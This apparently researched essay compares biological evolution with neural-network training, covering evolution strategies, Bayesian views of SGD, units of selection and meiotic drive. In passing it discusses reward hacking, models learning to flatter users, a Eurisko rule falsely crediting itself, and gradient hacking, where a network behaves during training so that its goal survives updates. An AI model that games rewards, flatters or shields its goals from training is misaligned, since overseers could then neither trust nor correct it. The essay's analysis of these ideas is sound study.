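Suppose the label is $y = z^3 - 3z$. Its correlation with $z$ is zero, because the average of $z^4 - 3z^2$ is $3 - 3 = 0$, and so is its correlation with $z^2$. A correlational learner therefore learns nothing about the hidden direction from the simplest queries. But $y^2$ is strongly correlated with $z^2$, so a learner that could square the labels would find the direction much sooner. Reusing data has a similar effect. The first step on an example moves the neuron's weights in proportion to the label, so the neuron's response to that example now depends on the label. The second step applies a nonlinear function to this response and multiplies the result by the label again. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models (2025)* places such an update outside the correlational class for the same reason.

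For this label, the correlational limit is about $d^{1.5}$ examples, or 32,000 when $d$ is 1,000. Lee and colleagues proved that SGD with reused batches needs only about $d$ examples, multiplied by logarithmic factors, for any label that is a polynomial in $z$. Their theorem covers a version of SGD that trains the network's layers one after the other. They also trained a standard network of 1,024 neurons on the label above. After 16,384 steps on one fixed batch, it reached a low error with a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. With a fresh batch of eight examples at every step, it made no progress toward finding the direction, even after more than $d^2$ examples.

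For some non-polynomial labels, even general statistical queries need far more examples than are necessary in principle. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the gap as $d$ examples in principle against $d^{s/2}$ for statistical queries, where $s$ measures how hard the direction is to detect from the label. With $s = 4$ and $d = 100$, that is roughly 100 examples against 10,000.

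### Evolution strategies on large networks

Engineers have tested score-based search with evolution strategies, which, like CMA-ES, score randomly perturbed copies of a network. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived the method for reinforcement learning in 2017. Using 1,440 processor cores, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. An hour of training with evolution strategies did better than a day with a standard gradient-based method on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. Evolution strategies required three to ten times as much data, but they were easy to run across many machines because the machines needed to exchange little more than scores.

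Joel Lehman and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an evolution strategy does more than approximate a gradient, because it improves the *average* score of the perturbed copies and so favours parameters whose neighbours also do well. Suppose one bell-shaped peak has a height of 10 and a width of 0.1, and another has a height of 6 and a width of 2. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of 1, copies centred on the tall peak score 1.0 on average and copies centred on the broad one score 5.4, so the strategy favours the broad peak. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the averages are about 10 and 6, so it favours the tall one. In Lehman and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker, networks trained by an evolution strategy tolerated random changes to their parameters better than networks trained by a gradient-based method or a genetic algorithm. Biologists care about this kind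 of tolerance, and the walkers differed in it although all of them had learned to walk.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, which most researchers had believed such methods could not do. They perturbed all the parameters at once and tested only 30 perturbed copies per step. In a billion dimensions, a gradient estimate from 30 random perturbations typically lies at 89.99 degrees to the true gradient. The method still scored higher than two common reinforcement-learning algorithms on an arithmetic puzzle, possibly because a pre-trained model needs changes in only a few directions, so nearly all the random movement is harmless.

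The comparison also favoured the evolution strategy in one respect. In reinforcement learning, the gradient comes from the scores of sampled answers, so it is noisy too, and the noise tends to grow with the number of random choices in each answer, whereas an evolution strategy makes all its random choices in the parameters at the start. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next word of a document, the gradient comes from the correct word and is much more informative, so success at fine-tuning doesn't show that selection on scores could replace gradients there.

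Qiu and colleagues call their evolution strategy "fundamentally different" from reinforcement learning. They found it less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't want. When they rewarded only short answers, the reinforcement-learning method sometimes produced short nonsense, while the evolution strategy did not. If this holds generally, two methods can reach different solutions even when they work from the same scores.

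### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Selection with fixed fitnesses has the form of Bayes' rule, so another way to compare solutions is to ask whether SGD arrives at each possible network about as often as a Bayesian sampler would. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They trained networks many times from random starting points and counted how often SGD arrived at each "function", defined as the labels a network gives to a small test set. They then estimated how often each function would turn up if parameters were drawn at random and only the networks that fit the training data were kept.

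The second procedure is a single round of selection, with no heredity and no gradient. Running it directly is impractical because a random network almost never fits thousands of examples, so Mingard and colleagues mostly used a mathematical approximation. The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated over many orders of magnitude. Most parameter settings that fit the data also give simple functions with low error on new data, and they concluded that this explains most of why large networks generalise. The training method had a smaller effect, which depended on settings such as the batch size.

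Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found by guessing parameters until they fit the training data could generalise about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, on problems small enough for guessing to work. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that widening networks improved generalisation when they were trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but not when they were found by guessing, so in that case the benefit came from SGD. Making the networks deeper affected both kinds in much the same way.

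Chen, Lau and colleagues compared the order in which solutions appear in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). A Bayesian with $n$ examples prefers the type of solution with the smallest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's loss per example and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. A low $\lambda$ means that many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 2$, and another has a loss of 0.05 and $\lambda = 6$. With 100 examples the totals are 19 and 33, so the simpler solution wins. With 1,000 examples they are 114 and 91, so the more accurate one wins, and the switch comes at about 500.

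Chen and colleagues studied a very small network that has to fit several features into two dimensions, where they settle at the corners of polygons. Under SGD, the network often stayed at one polygon for a while, then moved to another with lower loss and higher $\lambda$. A Bayesian would follow the same order, but it would switch because more data arrives, whereas SGD switches as training continues on the same data. Chen and colleagues proposed that the switches in SGD generally have a Bayesian counterpart, but one toy model can't establish this.

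Mutation and testing has a firmer connection to Bayesian sampling than SGD does. Whitelam and colleagues note that if their procedure sometimes accepts harmful mutations, it eventually visits each parameter setting in proportion to $e^{-\beta U}$, where $U$ is the loss and $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. If $\beta U$ is the negative log-likelihood of the data, this is the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. With their value of $\beta = 1{,}000$, the procedure visits a setting about 22,000 times less often if its loss is 0.01 higher. Reaching these proportions can take a very long time. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* reports that a type of noisy gradient descent can learn from the fewest possible examples, but needs exponential memory or running time. If the procedure never accepts a harmful mutation, it may stay near one local minimum permanently.

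### Where reasoning from evolution misleads

A common rule of thumb in biology is that each step towards a complex organ has to be useful when it appears. The rule is partly true of both natural selection and gradient descent, but gradient descent can develop parts that depend on one another together if each is already slightly present. Suppose that a network's score is the product $ab$ of two parameters. If both are zero, both slopes are zero, and gradient descent is stuck, as is a population that waits for single mutations. But if random starting values put both at 0.1, each slope is 0.1, and a step with a learning rate of 1 raises both to 0.2. This quadruples the score, whereas raising only one parameter to 0.2 would have doubled it.

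The two processes also differ in how small a benefit they can use. In an asexual population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by one part in a million is only about 1 per cent more likely to take over than a neutral one, so its fate depends almost entirely on chance. A gradient step can make a thousand improvements of that size at once. Evolution rarely preserves an advantage this slight, but we can't infer from this that training won't.

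In Valiant's model, a genome changes according to the combined score over many experiences, so no single experience has a separate effect. A gradient, however, contains terms from individual examples, which is why a network can store a name or telephone number that appeared in only a few training documents. Evolved instincts reflect conditions that recurred over many generations, so someone reasoning from them would underestimate how much a network can retain about one event.

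It is less clear whether selection and gradient descent both find solutions that tolerate damage. An evolution strategy with large perturbations favours tolerance directly, as high mutation rates do in populations. Plain SGD doesn't score perturbed copies, so any similar tolerance has to come from the noise in its batches or from the shape of the loss. The robustness of organisms to mutation therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will keep working after its parameters are rounded off, and engineers who need it to should test it.

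## Which unit, if any, do a network's adaptations belong to?

Parts of a trained network often suit its task very well, however they arose. If the network also flatters its users or cheats on tests, people want to know whether that disposition benefits the network, some part of it, or something outside it. Biologists have struggled to answer the same question about animal traits, partly because "unit of selection" combines several questions.

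### Four questions under one name

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates four of these questions:

- What interacts with the environment as a whole, so that some structures leave more copies than others?
- What passes on its structure to later generations?
- What has the adaptations?
- What benefits in the long run?

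Dawkins would say that a swift deer interacts with its environment and has the legs, while its genes benefit and pass on their structure. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, instead argued that interactors are the causal unit of selection and exist at several levels, including genes and organisms.

"Adaptation" has two meanings here. Selection made dark moths more common in industrial areas, but dark moths already existed. The beaks of Darwin's finches accumulated changes until they went beyond anything in the ancestral population. Lloyd calls the moths' colour a selection-product adaptation and the beaks engineering adaptations. An interactor need not have engineering adaptations, and she thinks assuming that it must is the most common mistake in these debates.

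For Dawkins, "benefit" also has a narrow meaning. A beneficiary must start the causal pathway that leads to the benefit, not merely gain from it. Genes qualify because they help to build the deer's legs, but a species that lasts longer because its members run fast does not.

The level at which someone measures performance can matter a great deal. Lloyd describes chicken breeders who had long selected for improvements of about 1 per cent in egg-laying, but had stopped getting them because the hens fought. When the breeders selected whole groups that got along, egg-laying rose by up to 60 per cent in six generations. The groups were interactors because the breeders chose among them.

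### Five candidates in training

Lloyd doesn't discuss neural networks, but one can put her questions to each thing that training might be said to favour:

| Candidate | Interacts as a whole? | Passes on its structure? | Benefits? | Has adaptations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | No | Persists but never multiplies | No | No |
| A circuit | Partly, where circuits compete | Persists but never multiplies | Possibly | Yes |
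| A type of output | Yes, where a program scores answers | Only through the parameters | Gains share passively | Yes, at least like the moths |
| The whole network | Yes, but has no rivals in plain SGD | Yes, when engineers copy it | Only where networks compete | Yes |
| The training recipe | Through the networks it produces | Yes | Nearly as a gene does | Yes |

SGD calculates a separate slope for every parameter, but each slope depends on the other parameters. If a network's score is the product $ab$, raising $a$ increases the score when $b$ is positive and lowers it when $b$ is negative. The benefit of raising $a$ therefore can't be defined without $b$, even though the separate slopes make the parameters look like separate competitors.

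Circuits are better candidates for the unit of adaptation. In the modular addition networks, circular representations competed to survive, and training built the survivors into a working mechanism for addition, which is an engineering adaptation. Whether a circuit benefits depends on whether its gain can ever differ from the network's.

In reinforcement learning, types of answer interact with a program that scores them, and the scores change their shares. In the example where flattery rose from 40 to 52 per cent, flattering answers were like the dark moths, since the model already gave them. Long answers are harder to classify. If a good answer requires 100 correct choices in a row and the model makes each correctly half the time, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. If training raises each choice to 99 per cent, the answer's probability becomes about 37 per cent. The answer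 was always possible but would almost certainly never have appeared before training, so whether it lies beyond the original range of variation depends on whether the population contains every possible answer or only the likely ones. In either case, the text doesn't start the process that repeats it, because the parameters generate it afresh each time. By Dawkins's standard, an answer therefore receives credit without being a beneficiary.

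A network's adaptations belong most clearly to the whole network, because the loss scores its combined output, much as the breeders scored a whole group of hens. In plain SGD, though, the network doesn't compete with other networks. When engineers train several networks and copy the best, the network interacts, passes on its structure and benefits, as an asexual organism does.

The last candidate is the recipe, meaning the code, data mixture and settings that produce a network. Developers reuse recipes that gave good models, altering them a little each time, so a recipe contributes to its own reuse through the models it produces. Critics of the evolution analogy prefer this comparison, in which the recipe is like the genes and the trained network is like the body. Engineers choose the alterations, so the variation isn't blind and breeding is the closer parallel. A recipe can also succeed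 without serving its users' interests. If its data happen to include the questions on a popular test, its models will score well and other developers may adopt it, although the models are no better. But a recipe has no goals, and it can spread without its networks caring about it.

### Meiotic drive

*Selfish migrants* explains that most genetic elements spread by raising the fitness of the organism that carries them. Because the gene and the organism gain together, most traits can't show whether a gene is a unit in its own right. Meiotic drive can, because it lets a gene gain without the organism gaining. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two versions of a gene an even chance of ending up in the offspring, but a version that drives has a better than even chance.

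Lewontin's classic example is the t-haplotype, a block of linked genes in the house mouse. According to *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018), males with one copy put it into more than 90 per cent of their sperm. Suppose male carriers pass it on 90 per cent of the time, females pass it on half the time, embryos with two copies die, and carriers are otherwise healthy and mate at random. While the block is rare, the number of carriers grows by 40 per cent per generation. The block stops spreading when two thirds of adults carry a copy, at which point a fifth of all embryos die.

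Drivers of this type use a poison and an antidote. Strictly speaking, they are "sperm killers", because they disable sperm that lack them and do not alter meiosis. According to *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype*, a chromosome with the poison but without the antidote disables all the sperm, so these systems usually occur where chromosomes exchange few or no segments. Selection then favours further mutations that strengthen the drive.

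So the block fills all four of Lloyd's roles. It acts directly on rival sperm, passes on its structure, benefits, and has an adaptation for harming those sperm that is no use to the mouse. It can also affect the mouse's behaviour. *Selfish migrants* argues that selection can favour a driver that makes its carriers disperse. This makes sense for the block because embryos with two copies die, so it does best where few other mice carry it.

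*Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* describes how drivers create selection for genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress them. In one fruit fly species, a driver called *Dox* sits on the X chromosome, and a gene elsewhere, *Nmy*, suppresses it. Such conflict is better evidence of separate interests than any calculation, because each side has adaptations against the other.

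Genic pluralists hold that every case of selection has a gene-level description and that this dissolves the units question. Lloyd (2005) argues in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* that it doesn't. Meiotic drive supports her. A gene for swift legs and a meiotic driver both have gene-level descriptions, but only the driver gains by something it does to the organism's other genes.

### Why the average doesn't name a beneficiary

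The Price equation can give the same result for a helpful gene and a harmful one. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population carry one copy of a variant and nobody carries two, so the variant's share of gene copies is 0.20. Animals without it leave one offspring each. In one version of the story the variant makes legs swifter. In the other it is a driver that harms its carriers:

| | Swift legs | Driver |
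|---|---|---|
| Offspring per carrier | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Offspring of carriers that inherit it from them | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Variant's share afterwards | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Selection term, counting gene copies | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Part due to differences between animals | 0.05 | −0.033 |
| Part due to differences within animals | 0 | 0.083 |
| Average offspring per animal | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With gene copies as the population, the equation gives a rise of 0.05 in both cases, even though the animals gain in one and lose in the other.

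The two rows below it come from treating each animal as a group of two gene copies. *The Price Equation Program* shows that the transmission term then measures selection within groups. The split brings out the conflict, because the two parts have opposite signs, but it can't establish a conflict by itself. *Beyond formal equivalence* warns that mathematically identifiable components need not correspond to distinct causal processes. The earlier example of two deer herds gave a between-herd term although neither herd affected its members. Here we know who benefits because the example stipulated how the driver works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same point from Okasha, who used meiotic drive to show that two models can predict the same change in gene frequencies without having the same causal structure.

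Soubki and colleagues' result has the same limit. Their equation accounts for the spread of an unrewarded trait, but this doesn't imply that the trait benefited the model or anything else.

The best reply is that the Price equation doesn't need to specify a beneficiary if there is a stable place where rivals compete. In genetics, that place is the locus, a position on a chromosome where two versions of a gene compete in every generation. The same two versions compete for thousands of generations, one's gain is the other's loss, and each gains or loses partly because of its own effects. That is how a poison and an antidote could build up together. If training contained a place like this, its occupant would be the beneficiary, and the equation would measure how much it had gained.

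This reply is sound, and it makes the question empirical. Answers can compete for probability, which is a stable resource, but they do not initiate anything. Circuits are the more interesting case, provided that one circuit can succeed in a way that harms the network.

### One loss and many parts

In plain gradient descent, that is hard to arrange. Suppose a network has two circuits, with strengths $u$ and $v$, and its output is $u^2 + 0.8v^2$. The right output is 1. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of $0.1(u^2 + v^2)$ on large weights. If $r$ is the remaining error, small gradient steps change the strengths at the rates

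$$\dot u = u(2r - 0.2), \qquad \dot v = v(1.6r - 0.2).$$

While the error is large, both circuits grow. Once $r$ falls below 0.125, $v$ starts to shrink, but $u$ keeps growing until $r$ is 0.1. The network ends with $u^2 = 0.9$ and $v = 0$. Since $v$ would have survived on its own, $u$ displaced it by removing the error that made it grow. The total loss fell throughout and ended at 0.095, whereas $v$ alone would have left it at 0.117. This is like competition between two versions of a gene under fair meiosis, where one part loses without harm to the whole.

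A driver needs a way to succeed other than by contributing to the whole. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat described an example in 1983 in Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored the worth of each. One rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat's remedy was a small core of code that the other rules couldn't change, which played roughly the role of fair meiosis. Backpropagation has no such list to falsify, because it computes each parameter's credit from that parameter's actual effect on the loss.

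Some kinds of training do open a second route. If engineers train different parts of a network on different losses, one part's loss can fall while another's rises. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own training data. If a better answer has a probability of 0.001 and the program samples eight answers, the better one has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing. A habit that keeps the better answer rare therefore goes uncorrected, even though it lowers reward. Such a habit could easily arise by accident.

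AI safety researchers use the term gradient hacking for a trained network influencing its own updates. It is mostly hypothetical, and one comparison with biology distinguishes two forms. In one, the network has acquired a goal and behaves in training so that updates leave that goal unchanged, which resembles a cancer evading the immune system. In the other, particular circuits resist change, which resembles meiotic drive.

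The comparison with drive is weak when a circuit persists because altering it would raise the loss. A useful gene likewise persists because altering it would lower fitness, and it is not considered selfish. The comparison with cancer is also imperfect, because a cancer is a part that harms the whole, whereas a network that protects its goal is in conflict with its trainers. Such a network is more like an animal that hides a trait from its breeder. Neither case requires a unit of adaptation smaller than the network.

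Ågren and Clark give a further reason to expect little internal conflict. Selfish elements need sex and outbreeding to spread. In an asexual lineage, an element stays with the same genes, and lineages without it tend to outcompete those that carry it. A network that trains alone likewise has a single line of descent, and its circuits can't move to another network. But sex can also reduce conflict, because it favours genes that do well in combination with many others, and such genes usually have to help the organism. Gradient descent has no close counterpart to this shuffling of genes, although dropout is loosely similar.

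The prediction would change if parts could move between networks. Soubki and colleagues trained their language models through adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a network that otherwise stays fixed. People can copy an adapter from one network to another, so it could spread separately from the rest of the network, as a driver does.

A convincing case in a single network would resemble *Dox* and *Nmy*, with one part that grows although it makes the network worse and another that training has built to suppress it. The studies of competing circles and strategies found rivals, but no such pair.

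### From units to agents

Knowing what benefits from a disposition doesn't settle whose goal it expresses. The mouse may leave home because of a driver, but the mouse is the one that moves, and it doesn't want to spread a block of DNA. Okasha, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats an evolved entity as an agent only if it has "unity-of-purpose", meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal. A mouse with a driver doesn't quite meet this condition.

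A network doesn't pass just because it was trained on one loss, since parts that lower the same loss can contribute to different goals. A model that learns to predict novels needs some parts that help it write a kind doctor and others that help it write a murderer. Both lower the loss, but they help to express opposed goals.

The four views of the shared equations imply different answers about which unit, if any, a disposition such as agreeing with a user's wrong hint belongs to. If evolution and learning are a single process, as Vanchurin and colleagues hold, the disposition could belong to any level from the neuron to the network. Their theory gives no reason to prefer one level until somebody finds competition there.

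If gradient descent is the limit of selection on tiny mutations, entire parameter settings compete with one another. A disposition the network learns would then benefit the network's lineage, as a trait benefits an asexual clone. But the computer never ran the losing lineages, so the lineage benefits only in the sense that one can describe training as if the computer had run them.

If training selects nothing, the disposition has no beneficiary in Dawkins's sense. It may still get a function from the engineers, who wanted correct answers and supplied hints that were usually right. Any goal the network has must show up in how it works now, and its training history is only a clue to where to look.

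The view that selection acts inside training gives the most specific answer, but that answer depends on what competed. If answers competed, agreement spread because copying hints was rewarded, without any goal. If personas competed, agreement might belong to an obliging character that gained probability over others. Personas are the only candidates so far that resemble agents, since a character, unlike a circuit, can want something. But characters with different motives would accept the hint and gain equally, as the schemer and the kludge did, so choosing between them would take evidence about how the network computes its answer.
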